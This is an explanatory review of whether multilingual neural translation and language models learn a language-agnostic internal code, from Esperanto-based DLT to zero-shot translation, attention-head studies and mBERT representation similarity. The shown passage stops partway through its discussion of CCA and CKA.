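# Do multilingual neural models learn a language-agnostic internal code?

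## What a language-agnostic internal code would be

An interlingua is a representation of meaning that is independent of any particular language and serves as an intermediate step between the source and target languages in translation. Machine translation engineers spent decades trying to write one by hand. Researchers now use the term again for neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. A single network trained on text in many languages can often translate between two languages that were never paired in its training data (zero-shot translation). It can often also do a task in one language after learning it only in another (cross-lingual transfer). Both abilities suggest that the network represents meaning in a form that isn't specific to any language. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to large language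 models (LLMs), the general-purpose text generators behind chatbots. It proposes that an LLM translates by turning the source sentence into abstract features and then producing the target sentence from those features.

"Language-agnostic" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. Older interlingual machine translation is a good place to start because its designers had to specify exactly what they wanted from an interlingua.

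### The interlingua of rule-based translation

Hutchins (1995), in *Machine Translation*, a short history of the field, describes three basic designs for translation systems. A direct system translates one language into one other, such as Russian into English, and analyses the Russian only as far as the English output requires. A transfer system converts the source text into an abstract structure that still belongs to the source language, converts that into a matching structure for the target language, and then generates the translation. An interlingua system converts the source text into a representation common to all the languages in the system, and its generator for each target language works from that representation whatever the source language was.

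The interlingua design was attractive largely because it needs fewer programs. Each of n languages can be the source for n − 1 others, so the direct design needs n(n − 1) translators, while the interlingua design needs 2n programs, an analyser and a generator for each language. Both designs need six programs for three languages, but for twelve the direct design needs 132 and the interlingua design 24. A thirteenth language would add 24 direct translators or two interlingual programs. The transfer design saves less, since it still needs a component for each ordered pair, though a smaller one than a full translator. But Hutchins notes that the interlingua itself becomes far more complex, because the analyser has to resolve every ambiguity that could matter to any target language.

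Designers tried artificial languages, sets of semantic primitives and "universal" vocabularies. Distributed Language Translation (DLT), a project of the Dutch software company BSO, used Esperanto. The sender's computer would translate a text into Esperanto and send it over the network to the receiver's computer, which would translate it into the reader's language. Toon Witkam, an engineer at BSO, had the idea in 1979, according to Witkam's *History and Heritage of the DLT (Distributed Language Translation) project* (2006).

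*DLT*, Witkam's 1988 overview, describes how the English-French prototype worked. A parser found every grammatical structure the English sentence could have, and about 250 rules turned these into all the formally possible Esperanto versions, sometimes a large number. A program then ranked the versions against a knowledge base of some 75,000 pairs of Esperanto words with related meanings, and the system asked the user, in plain English, which of the remaining readings was right. Another set of rules then produced the French. Choosing the right reading was the hard part. *Interlingual MT* (Witkam, 1987) reports a blind test by the linguist Alan Melby's team in which the English-to-Esperanto stage chose from an average of 18 alternatives. It picked the right one 32% of the time, and another 12% of its choices were ones that professional translators had marked as equally reasonable.

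People wrote this interlingua and could read it. One stated reason for choosing Esperanto was that the linguists and lexicographers who maintained the system needed quick access to its core, so the intermediate language had to be, in Witkam's words, "directly legible". The team first altered Esperanto to remove its ambiguities but later dropped nearly all of the changes, partly because context resolved them better and partly because ordinary Esperanto had a stock of existing texts. After spending up to six million ECU (the forerunner of the euro), the project ended in 1990 when no large investor came forward.

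### The machinery of a neural language model

Nobody writes the internal code of a neural model, and it consists of numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block transforms each position on its own. Both blocks add their output to the vector already there. For the vector x at one position,

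x after layer l = x before layer l + attention output + feed-forward output.

This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at a given token and layer is an activation. A neuron is a single unit inside the feed-forward block. At the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

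*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer takes its input through a linear projection, so it can pick up some directions in the stream and ignore the rest.

Transformers come in three arrangements (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). An encoder-decoder model has one stack of layers for the input and another for the output; translation was one of its original uses. An encoder-only model, such as BERT, learns to fill in masked words from the context on both sides, and produces representations rather than running text. A decoder-only model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Decoder-only models are now dominant (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, 2025).

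The obvious place to look for an interlingua in an encoder-decoder model is the vectors that pass from the encoder to the decoder. Engineers have sometimes built one there, with a special layer or a bottleneck. In the literature that Brinton and colleagues review, fully shared representations in those smaller systems did worse than representations with at least some language-specific parts. A decoder-only model has no such point between encoder and decoder. Researchers have instead proposed that its layers fall into three stages, which *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises as mapping the input language into a shared concept space, processing within that space, and mapping out into the output language. Nobody designed these stages into the model, so whether they exist has to be tested.

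If translation runs through a common representation, the quality of each language pair should be predictable from one number for the source language and one for the target. That takes 2n numbers for n languages, instead of n(n − 1). Brinton and colleagues modelled the BLEU scores (a measure of word overlap with a reference translation) of two LLMs as the sum of a source number and a target number. This accounted for 93% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B and 88% in Aya-23-8B. The result is evidence against separate machinery for every pair. It is weaker evidence for a common code, because Llama's scores varied about nine times as much across target languages as across source languages, and much of the fit may reflect how fluently the model writes each target language. Most claims about an internal code also concern the model's vectors, which translation scores don't measure.

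### Five claims under one name

A model's representations of two or more languages may be:

- **alignable**, when a simple map, such as a rotation, carries one language's set onto the other's;
- **shared**, when translations get nearly the same vector in one model, apart from a constant offset for each language;
- **interchangeable**, when one language's vector can replace another's and the rest of the computation still uses it correctly;
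- **language-free**, when no method can recover the language of the input from the representation;
- **verbalizable**, when a text in a human language can state the content with little loss.

Two models' word vectors can be alignable without the models sharing a code. Suppose one model has learned only English and another only French, and each represents words in two dimensions. The English model puts "dog" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 1). The French model puts "chien" (dog) at (0, 1) and "chat" (cat) at (−1, 0). A quarter turn maps the English vectors exactly onto the French ones, so the two sets are alignable. But neither model could use the other's vectors directly, because the English vector for "cat" is the French vector for "dog". Similarly, Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a transformer's whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave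 the model's behaviour unchanged (they set aside a normalisation step). Neuron activations can't be rotated freely in this way, because a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

Now put both languages in one model, with "fast" at (0, 0), "slow" at (1, 0), and their French translations "rapide" at (0, 5) and "lent" at (1, 5). Every French word sits five units above its English counterpart. Subtract that offset and the translations coincide, so the representations are shared in the sense above. Whether they count as "aligned" depends on the test. Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, a survey, define two versions for a similarity function s, where u_i and v_i are the vectors of a translation pair in languages U and V:

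weak alignment: s(u_i, v_i) > s(u_i, v_j) for every other word v_j of V

strong alignment: s(u_i, v_i) > s(u_i, u_j) for every other word u_j of U

Measured by distance, "fast" passes the weak test because "rapide" is 5 units away and "lent" is about 5.1. It fails the strong test because "slow" is only 1 unit away. The example takes its words, but not its coordinates, from *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022). Two languages can therefore score high on the weak test and still lie far apart, as *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) also warns. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses "weak alignment" differently, to mean that similarity rises with relatedness in meaning.

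Such offsets occur in practice. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) takes single words in the translation model NLLB-200 and divides the distance between different concepts by the distance between translations of the same concept. A ratio near 1 would mean no grouping by meaning. The ratio rose from 1.15 in the raw vectors to 2.46 once each language's offset was subtracted.

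Two vectors can be nearly equal without being interchangeable, because later layers may respond to the small difference or offset between them. Testing whether they are interchangeable requires activation patching, in which an experimenter takes an activation from a run on one language, inserts it into a run on another, and observes what the model then produces.

A representation can pass that test and still reveal which language it came from. For example, the first two numbers of a vector might hold the meaning, while the third is 1 for English and 2 for French. If all the later layers give the third number zero weight, swapping an English vector for its French equivalent doesn't change the output, but a classifier can still use that number to identify the language every time. Hämmerl and colleagues therefore treat failed language identification as a stricter standard than strong alignment,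 and they think it is too strict. They conjecture that cross-lingual transfer needs only some projection of the vectors in which task-relevant features outweigh language-specific ones. Strong alignment would guarantee such a projection but isn't necessary for it.

A decoder-only model is also unlikely to use a language-free code throughout, because everything that reaches the output passes through the residual streams. If the vectors at every position in some layer were language-free, no later layer could recover the language, and the model could not reliably continue a French text in French. A language-free code is also not necessarily useful, since a model that assigned the same vector to every input would have one.

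Verbalizability, or how fully a vector's content can be put into words, is also distinct from language-agnosticism. A vector that encoded only the English word "slow" would be easy to verbalize but specific to English. Another might work equally well in fifty languages yet encode a spatial layout, or fine differences in likelihood, that a page of prose could only approximate. Natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into text and then rebuild the activation from the text, are one attempt to measure how much the text leaves out.

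### Words and distinctions without a counterpart

Languages divide up meaning differently, and any interlingua has to handle this. English has "know" where French has "savoir", for knowing a fact, and "connaître", for being acquainted with someone or something. Hutchins (1984), in *Methods of Linguistic Analysis in Machine Translation*, uses this example to distinguish transfer systems from interlingua systems. "Know" is not ambiguous in English, so a transfer system's English analyser can leave it as it is, and the English-French component chooses the French verb. An interlingua system has to establish which kind of knowing is meant while analysing the English, even if the target language has only one verb. The same difficulty arose in DLT on the target side, where a language might have many words for snow. The program searched the context for clues and, if it found none, chose the least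 specific word.

A neural model has more flexibility than a rule-writer did, since a vector can lie between two senses of a word or leave the sense undecided. How much context the model can use depends on its architecture. An encoder can use a verb's object to work out which sense is meant. In a decoder-only model, the activation at "know" is identical in "I know Marie" and "I know why", because the word that would settle the sense comes later.

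Where the English vector does leave the sense open, several of the five claims hold only partly. Neither a rotation nor a constant offset can map one point onto two, so alignment and sharing can be only approximate. Interchangeability holds in one direction. A model given the vector for "savoir" in an English run can output "know", because English doesn't need the extra detail. But a model given the vector for "know" in a French run has to find the missing detail elsewhere in the sentence or guess. Hämmerl and colleagues list cultural differences in meaning and differences of grammatical type among the reasons the spaces of two languages may not have the same shape. They suspect that fully reconciling the spaces would discard valuable information.

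Obligatory grammar gives a clearer example. The Turkish pronoun "o" covers "he", "she" and "it", and a faithful representation of a Turkish sentence leaves the gender open where the sentence does. But a vector with the gender open is evidence that the source was not an English sentence with "he" or "she". To remove that evidence, the model would have to invent a gender for the Turkish or discard the one in the English. DLT's first design handled this case with separate pronouns for neutral, masculine and feminine ("li", "hi" and "ŝi"), which preserve the meaning but also the evidence about the source language. In such cases, being language-free conflicts with keeping exactly what the source expressed, so it seems a poor requirement for a good interlingua. Verbalizability seems a better one. English has no single word for "savoir", but it can express the meaning with a longer phrase, "know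 as a fact".

DLT's engineers could read their interlingua because they had chosen a human language as the code. It remains an open question whether people could also read a code that a network has learned for itself, and whether the code's independence from any one language would make it easier or harder to read.

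## Translation between language pairs never seen in training

In 2016 Google supported translation for more than a hundred languages, which in principle called for about ten thousand networks, one for each ordered pair. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, found that one network could translate between many language pairs. They kept an existing pre-transformer design, a recurrent encoder-decoder network, and changed only the data, starting each source sentence with a token that named the target language, such as one meaning "into Spanish". No token named the source language, so the network had to infer it from the words. All languages shared the same parameters and a vocabulary of about 32,000 word pieces.

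A network trained this way on Portuguese-English and English-Spanish sentences also accepts a Portuguese sentence with the token for Spanish, a combination absent from its training data. The team initially expected this not to work at all, but it did. How well it worked depends on what the scores measure.

### BLEU, and what the Google system scored

BLEU compares a system's output with a human reference translation by counting the word sequences they share:

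BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. B penalises output shorter than the reference. If the output has c words and the reference has r, B is 1 when c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

If the reference is "the committee approved the new budget on Tuesday" and the output is "the committee approved the budget on Tuesday", all seven output words match, as do five of the six two-word sequences, three of the five three-word sequences and one of the four four-word sequences. The output is one word short, so BLEU multiplies the score by a penalty of 0.87, which gives about 52. But "on Tuesday the panel passed the new budget" scores zero, because it has no four-word sequence in common with the reference. Researchers reduce this problem by pooling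 the counts over a whole test set. BLEU still measures wording more directly than meaning, and scores for different target languages or test sets aren't comparable.

Johnson and colleagues' scores for Portuguese to Spanish were:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, trained on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish | 21.62 |
| Zero-shot, trained on both pairs in both directions | 24.75 |
| Through English, in two steps | 30.91 |
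| Trained directly on Portuguese→Spanish | 31.50 |
| The 24.75 network after brief training on some Portuguese→Spanish text | 31.77 |

For Spanish to Japanese, a larger network covering twelve language pairs scored 9.14 zero-shot and 18.00 when it translated into English first.

The most informative comparison is with translation through English, which scored twice as high as direct translation from Spanish to Japanese. The network could translate Spanish into English and English into Japanese, so it could evidently interpret Spanish and produce Japanese. If it carried the meaning between them in a full interlingua, a detour through English text should only have lost information. The direct route therefore lacked something, though not necessarily the meaning. The last row of the table suggests that what was missing was fairly easy to supply, since about a tenth of the parallel text used for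 the direct system closed the whole gap.

### Pictures of the network's vectors

Johnson and colleagues also examined the internal vectors of a network trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. They collected 74 triples of sentences with the same meaning in the three languages and had the network translate each sentence into the other two. A third of the resulting 444 translations were between Japanese and Korean, a pair absent from its training data. At each step of a translation, the decoder uses a context vector, a weighted average of the encoder's output vectors. The 444 translations produced 9,978 context vectors.

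The team plotted the context vectors using t-SNE, a method that reduces vectors to two or three dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. The vectors clustered by sentence. One cluster, for instance, held translations of a statement about the height of the stratosphere and included all three source languages.

This is evidence that the representations were shared, but it has little bearing on the stronger claims. A t-SNE plot doesn't preserve distances between clusters, and the team didn't test interchangeability by replacing one language's vectors with another's.

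The same paper reports less clear results for other networks. In one trained on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish, the plot of 459 translations had a large region made up mostly of zero-shot translations from Portuguese to Spanish, which tended to have lower BLEU scores. The team then measured how far each zero-shot translation's vectors lay from those for the same sentence in a trained pair. This distance had a correlation of −0.42 with BLEU, a moderate tendency for closer vectors to go with better translations. A network can therefore translate an unseen pair using representations that only partly match those it uses for trained pairs, so successful zero-shot translation doesn't establish that the network has one common code.

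### Output in the wrong language

Many zero-shot failures are off-target translations, meaning that the output is in the wrong language. Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, trained a network at Google to translate between English and French and between English and German. When it translated from German to French, its output was in French only 60% of the time. From French to German, its output was in German 54% of the time. The remaining outputs were in English or the source language.

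The problem was worse with more languages. *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2020) describes a single network trained on 100 languages, with English as the source or target of every training pair. On unseen pairs, it averaged 3.97 BLEU and produced the right language 36% of the time. Separate networks that translated into English first and then into the target language averaged 12.98 BLEU and produced the right language 85% of the time. When translating one French sentence into German, the single network produced a mixture of languages in which the English verb "consulted" had a French plural ending.

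A low zero-shot score can understate how well a network carries meaning across languages, because the network may translate accurately into the wrong language. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) give an example in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, where a French sentence about an opinion poll, marked for translation into German, comes out in fluent and accurate English. The network conveyed the meaning but chose the wrong language. Across 90 unseen directions, 29% of their network's outputs were in the wrong language (95% from Turkish to Gujarati), and 77% of these wrong-language outputs were in English. Every French sentence in training was paired with an English one, so the network could learn to translate French into English and ignore the token that marks the target language.

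Output in the wrong language explains only part of the gap between zero-shot translation and translation through English. When Arivazhagan and colleagues rescored only the sentences that came out in the right language, zero-shot translation still trailed by 0.5 BLEU in one direction and 2.7 in the other. These figures may understate the gap, since the sentences that come out in the right language may well be the easier ones.

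The second is that the encoder's output mixes the choice of language with the meaning. When Chen and colleagues gave their encoder the same French sentences marked for different target languages, the outputs for most well-resourced targets overlapped with one another and with those for English. This left the decoder with little information about which language to write. Giving each language its own output vocabulary separated these outputs, cut the off-target rate to 5% and raised BLEU from 10.2 to 12.4. When they separated the input vocabularies as well, 84% of outputs were off target and BLEU fell to 2.1. They suggest that a network with no shared vocabulary learns a false link between input and output languages.

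Qu, Ding and Watanabe (2024) argue in *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder* that the encoder doesn't produce a language-agnostic code. As a baseline, they had their networks "translate" sentences into the same language, such as English into English, and then measured the similarity between encoder vectors at each layer. The German→English vectors grew steadily more similar to the English→English ones through the layers, and in the top layers the target language mattered most. Within a single target language, vectors for words with the same meaning clustered across source languages. On this account, the source languages share a code, but it differs for each target language. That would explain why some earlier studies found that representations grouped by meaning and others found that they grouped by target language.

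The result probably depends on where the target token goes. These networks, like Google's, receive it at the start of the encoder's input, so the encoder can begin preparing for the target language immediately. The result is somewhat at odds with the Google plots, where clusters mixed target languages as well as source languages. However, those plots came from a recurrent network with three languages, while Qu and colleagues used transformers trained on 15 or 19.

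Both kinds of failure respond to training. Zhang and colleagues had their network translate target-language text back into randomly chosen languages and then trained it on the resulting artificial pairs. Output in the right language rose from 36% to 86%, and BLEU from 3.97 to 10.11. Arivazhagan and colleagues added no new pairs. They changed what the network was trained to minimise:

loss = translation error + λ × distance between the encodings of parallel sentences

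The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. Because every pair included an English sentence, this term pulled French and German encodings towards English ones, and so towards each other.

| | German→French | French→German |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, ordinary training | 17.00 | 11.84 |
| Zero-shot, with the added term | 25.85 | 20.18 |
| Through English | 26.25 | 20.18 |

Scores on the trained pairs hardly changed. Ordinary training had also brought the vectors for parallel sentences closer together, but they stopped converging partway. Sharing all the parameters therefore encourages a common code but doesn't guarantee one. A network with enough capacity can do well on its trained pairs while keeping languages partly separate, and the usual training objective doesn't penalise this.

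### Interlinguas built into the network

Other engineers tried to force a language-agnostic code through the architecture. Lu, Keung and colleagues (2018), in *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, gave each language its own encoder and decoder and put one shared layer between them. This layer turned every source sentence into 50 vectors, which were the only information about the sentence that the decoder received. The model used no tokens to identify the source or target language.

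The layer alone wasn't enough, and the network at first scored below 1 BLEU between French and Russian, which it had never seen paired. All the training pairs included English, so the French encoder fed only the English decoder, while the English encoder fed the decoders of the other languages. No decoder received both English and French input, so training didn't require the two encoders to produce a common format. Lu and colleagues fixed this by also training the network to reproduce sentences in their original language, so that the English decoder had to handle English input as well as French.

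With that addition, the network scored 18.24 from French to Russian and 30.08 from Spanish to French. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a Google-style network scored 8.77 and 15.04 on the same pairs. Translating through English scored higher, at 20.87 and 31.84, and training directly on those pairs scored higher still, at 28.29 and 41.38. On trained pairs, the network scored about one point lower than a dedicated network from English to French, but nearly two points higher from English to Finnish, which had less data.

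Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the shared layer's vectors to tell positive from negative English reviews of restaurants and shops, then applied it to German and French reviews. It classified 89.2% of the German reviews and 91.1% of the French ones correctly. A classifier that always answered "positive" would have done almost as well, since 86.7% of the German reviews and 88.5% of the French ones were positive.

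Later versions had similar trade-offs. Mao, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Variable-length Neural Interlingua Representations for Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation*, let the number of vectors vary with the sentence, and compared this with the fixed-length design on three collections of text:

| | Zero-shot, OPUS | Zero-shot, IWSLT | Zero-shot, Europarl | Into English, OPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
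| No interlingua layer | 16.5 | 13.1 | 29.0 | 36.8 |
| Fixed length | 18.2 | 12.7 | 17.4 | 35.3 |
| Variable length | 18.9 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| Through English | 22.0 | 19.9 | 29.5 | – |

The fixed-length layer helped on one collection and did badly on another. The variable-length layer improved zero-shot scores on all three but lowered scores for translation into English by 2.8 points. Part of that loss came from the component that predicted how many vectors to use, which was exactly right only about 20% of the time. Supplying the correct number recovered 1.2 points.

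In these experiments, forcing a model to use a common code usually improved zero-shot translation but made translation between the trained pairs somewhat worse. The exception was the loss term added by Arivazhagan and colleagues, which did little harm to the trained pairs, though they tested it on only three and five languages. It may have done so little harm because it penalizes differences between encodings without passing every sentence through a new layer.

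### Large language models: predicting the score of every pair

Zero-shot translation is hard to test in an LLM because the training text includes an unknown amount of translated material, so researchers can rarely be sure that two languages never appeared together. Brinton and colleagues instead test three predictions of their interlingua hypothesis: a model's separate skill in each of two languages should predict its translation scores between them, the model should use the same components for many language pairs and for single-language tasks, and monolingual text should improve translation almost as much as parallel text does.

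For the first they took 18 languages and asked whether a model's performance in each language alone predicts how well it translates between them. If l_S and l_T are its results in the source and target languages, the two candidate formulas are

BLEU = b₀ + b₁ l_S + b₂ l_T

BLEU = b₀ + b₁ l_S + b₂ l_T + b₃ (l_S × l_T)

The best predictor was GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in many languages. With it, the first formula explained 73.9% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's scores and the second explained 74.1%. Both explained 51.0% for Aya-23-8B. A grammar test explained much less, 29% for Llama and 24% for Aya. The extra term barely improved the fit, which Brinton and colleagues take as evidence against machinery for particular language pairs. The closer fit reported earlier, 93.2% for Llama, used free parameters for 24 languages instead of test results.

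An invented table shows what "no pair-specific term" means. Each entry in the first two score columns is 20 plus a number for the source language (English +4, French +2, Xhosa −6) plus a number for the target language (German +5, Thai −5). Each entry in the last two columns is a source number (1, 0.9 or 0.5) multiplied by a target number (30 or 20).

| Source | Into German (sum) | Into Thai (sum) | Into German (product) | Into Thai (product) |
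|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29 | 19 | 30 | 20 |
| French | 27 | 17 | 27 | 18 |
| Xhosa | 19 | 9 | 15 | 10 |

In the "sum" columns, German scores 10 points higher than Thai from every source language. A pair-specific effect would exist if, for example, the model were especially good at translating French into Thai and that score rose from 17 to 23. German would then lead by 4 points from French and by 10 from the other two sources, and no choice of source and target numbers could reproduce the table.

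The gap in the "product" columns isn't constant either. German leads by 10 points from English and by 5 from Xhosa, even though each score still comes from one number per language, with nothing specific to the pair. An interlingua should arguably produce this multiplication. If the model preserves half the meaning when it reads the source, even perfect writing in the target language can convey only that half. The product term in the second formula therefore doesn't test for pair-specific machinery. It has one coefficient for all pairs, so it can't represent an unusual facility for French to Thai or for Spanish to Portuguese. Its failure to help shows only that the scores lack one particular kind of interaction between source and target.

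The fit with free numbers for each language is the better test, because any variance it leaves unexplained could be specific to pairs. But a pair can deviate substantially even when R² is high. If 23 replaces 17 in the invented table, the best-fitting sum still explains 95% of the variance. A high R² is easier to reach in this small example, which fits six scores with four free numbers, than in the study by Brinton and colleagues, which fitted 552 scores with 47. In their results, the 6.8% of variance left unexplained for Llama corresponds to a typical deviation about a quarter as large as the overall spread of scores. For Aya it is about a third. Those deviations might be noise or real effects of particular pairs. Repeating the fit on a second set of sentences would help to separate the two, because real effects should recur.

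Pair-specific machinery could also produce additive scores. The table could look just the same if each of the six entries in the "sum" columns came from a separately trained network, with no parameters in common. If Xhosa is hard to read because little Xhosa text exists, and Thai is hard to match word for word with a reference, those difficulties would affect all six networks. Brinton and colleagues don't report the natural control, which would be to fit the same formula to the scores of separately trained networks. Without it, their result is evidence only against a model whose skill varies haphazardly from pair to pair.

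### The same components for many pairs

The second prediction concerns the model's parts. Each attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Brinton and colleagues looked for heads that make a correct translation more likely when the model has the matching source sentence than when it has a different one. They estimated every head's effect using activation patching, approximated with gradients to save computation. They did this for all 56 translation directions among eight languages, including Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew.

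A small set of attention heads influenced translation much more than the rest. In Llama, the strongest were in layers 13 and 14. Nine of the top ten ranked among the 30 most influential heads in all 56 translation directions, and the tenth did so in 55. Heads that made the correct translation more likely in one direction nearly always did the same in the others. Their effects were much smaller in control prompts where the target sentence didn't translate the source, so the heads weren't simply making fluent text more likely.

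This is better evidence than the scores, because we wouldn't expect a model with separate machinery for each pair to rely on the same heads for all of them. How much it shows about a language-agnostic code depends on what the heads do. They may mainly retrieve information from the source sentence, and many languages can share a head that does this even if the information is represented differently in each language. Heads of this general kind are often shared. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that all five languages it tested shared 45.9% of the "retrieval heads" in Llama-3.1-8B.

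That paper's figure for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, was 57.6%. Still, a head applies the same matrices to every input. If it is useful for Hindi and German, the information it needs probably lies in similar directions of the residual stream for both.

Brinton and colleagues then disabled the ten most helpful heads for each target language by replacing their outputs with averages. BLEU fell in all eight target languages, about twice as much as when they disabled ten random heads from the same layers. The model also became worse at telling right from wrong answers on GlobalMMLU, again by more than with random heads, so the heads aren't used only for translation.

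The grammar test, which measures how strongly a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, gave a weaker result. Disabling the translation heads lowered Llama's average margin by 0.092, from 8.64, while disabling random heads lowered it by 0.069. In Aya, disabling random heads lowered the margin more (0.045) than disabling the translation heads did (0.026). Brinton and colleagues point out that disabling the translation heads lowered the margin in every language, but they accept that the effect is no larger than that of disabling random heads and that the translation heads "are not completely task-agnostic". Their hypothesis is also more about features than heads, and when they repeated the search on features, the translation effect was less distinct from the controls.

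### Learning to translate without translations

To test the third prediction, the team chose Xhosa, a South African language that the models handled poorly. They trained one copy of each model on text that was 80% Xhosa and 20% English, French and German, with no sentences paired with translations. They trained a second copy on Xhosa sentences paired with their English translations. They used 100 million tokens for each copy.

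| BLEU | Before | Unmatched text | Parallel text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa→English, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| Xhosa→English, TinyAya-3B | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| English→Xhosa, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| English→Xhosa, TinyAya-3B | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

From Xhosa into English, unmatched text gave Llama 99% of the improvement that parallel text did, and TinyAya 73%.

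If translation depended on a separate Xhosa-English mechanism, text that never paired Xhosa with English should have improved it much less. The result fits a model that could already express meaning in English and mainly needed to get better at interpreting Xhosa.

It doesn't show where that route came from. Llama could already translate Xhosa to some extent, and Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that parallel text in the original training may have been necessary for the common representations to form. Better reading of Xhosa would also help an existing mechanism specific to that language pair. When translating into Xhosa, Llama gained only 1.10 points from unmatched text, compared with 2.86 from parallel text, but all the scores in this direction are so low that the differences are hard to interpret. Neither kind of training consistently improved translation for German or Thai, which Llama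 already translated well.

The comparison is also slightly uneven because only the unmatched mixture included French and German, and including them helps a model retain what it has already learned. Llama's French→English score fell from 43.27 to 42.28 after training on the unmatched text and to 38.87 after training on the parallel text. Brinton and colleagues say the lack of French and German in the parallel text could account for some of that difference.

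They expect LLMs to translate through a mixture of mechanisms, not only an interlingua. Earlier work had found components that specialise in translating single words. Their search covered only the last position of the prompt, so it would have missed anything the model does while processing the source sentence. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters.

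## Whether translations get similar internal representations

To find out whether a model represents a sentence and its translation similarly, researchers have to compare their vectors directly. Much of this work started from an ability that encoder-only models showed in 2019, though nothing in their training seemed designed to produce it.

### Transfer in multilingual encoders

Multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google released in 2018, is a 12-layer encoder trained to fill in masked words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Its training used no matched translations, no token naming the language, and no objective that rewarded similar vectors for parallel sentences. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, trained it further to label parts of speech in one language and then tested it on another. After training on Urdu, it labelled 91.1% of Hindi words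 correctly, although the two languages use different scripts, compared with 97.1% after training on Hindi. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested mBERT on five tasks covering 39 languages and found it competitive with the best published transfer methods on each. XLM-R, a later encoder of the same kind that covers 100 languages, transfers better than mBERT.

Names and numbers often look alike across languages, so the model might just have matched word pieces the languages share. Pires and colleagues tested this by having models find names in text. An English-only BERT scored near zero on languages in other scripts, but mBERT scored between 40% and 70% even for language pairs with almost no word pieces in common.

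Transfer from English to Japanese was much worse, with only 49.4% of words labelled correctly. Pires and colleagues suggest that word order causes this. Models trained on languages that put the verb between subject and object averaged 81.6% on other languages of that type and 66.5% on languages that put the verb last. But models trained on verb-last languages did about equally badly on both types (64.2% and 64.0%), so word order can't be the whole explanation. Script also mattered. On text that mixed Hindi and English, accuracy was 86.6% with the Hindi in its own script and 50.4% with the Hindi in Latin letters, a form that mBERT's training text lacked.

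If translations have similar vectors, a classifier trained on the English ones should also work on the others. To test whether the vectors are similar, Pires and colleagues ran 5,000 pairs of English and German sentences through mBERT without further training and averaged the token vectors of each sentence. They computed the average difference between a German vector and its English counterpart, added it to each English vector, and looked for the nearest German vector. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest vector belonged to the correct translation more than half the time, whereas a random guess would be right once in 5,000 tries. Accuracy dropped somewhat in the last few layers, perhaps because the model needs language-specific information to predict a missing word.

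### The dispute over multilingual BERT

Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in the same year, in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*. They gave mBERT about 15,000 pairs of sentences in 28 languages, many of them machine translations, and compared the vectors at the classification token, a marker that BERT places at the start of every input. The similarity between languages fell from layer to layer until the last one. A tree they built from the similarity scores at layer 6 closely resembled linguists' family tree of the same languages. They argued that an interlingua should bring languages together as the model moves from words towards meaning, but mBERT seemed to be separating them.

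Other researchers, including Benjamin Muller and colleagues, found that languages converge in the middle layers. Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, traced the conflicting findings to differences in which vector represents a sentence and which index compares the two sets of vectors. A sentence's vector can be the one at the classification token or the average over all its tokens.

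Put the English sentence vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the vectors of their French translations in the rows of Y, and subtract each column's average. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the English columns and a weighted sum of the French columns that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max over a, b of corr(Xa, Yb)

It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. Singh and colleagues used a version called PWCCA, which gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the original vectors. Another version, SVCCA, first discards the directions in which the vectors vary little.

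Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of dot products. If K_ij is the dot product of English sentences i and j, and L_ij is the dot product of their French translations, then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The score is near 1 when sentences that are similar to each other in English are also similar to each other in French.

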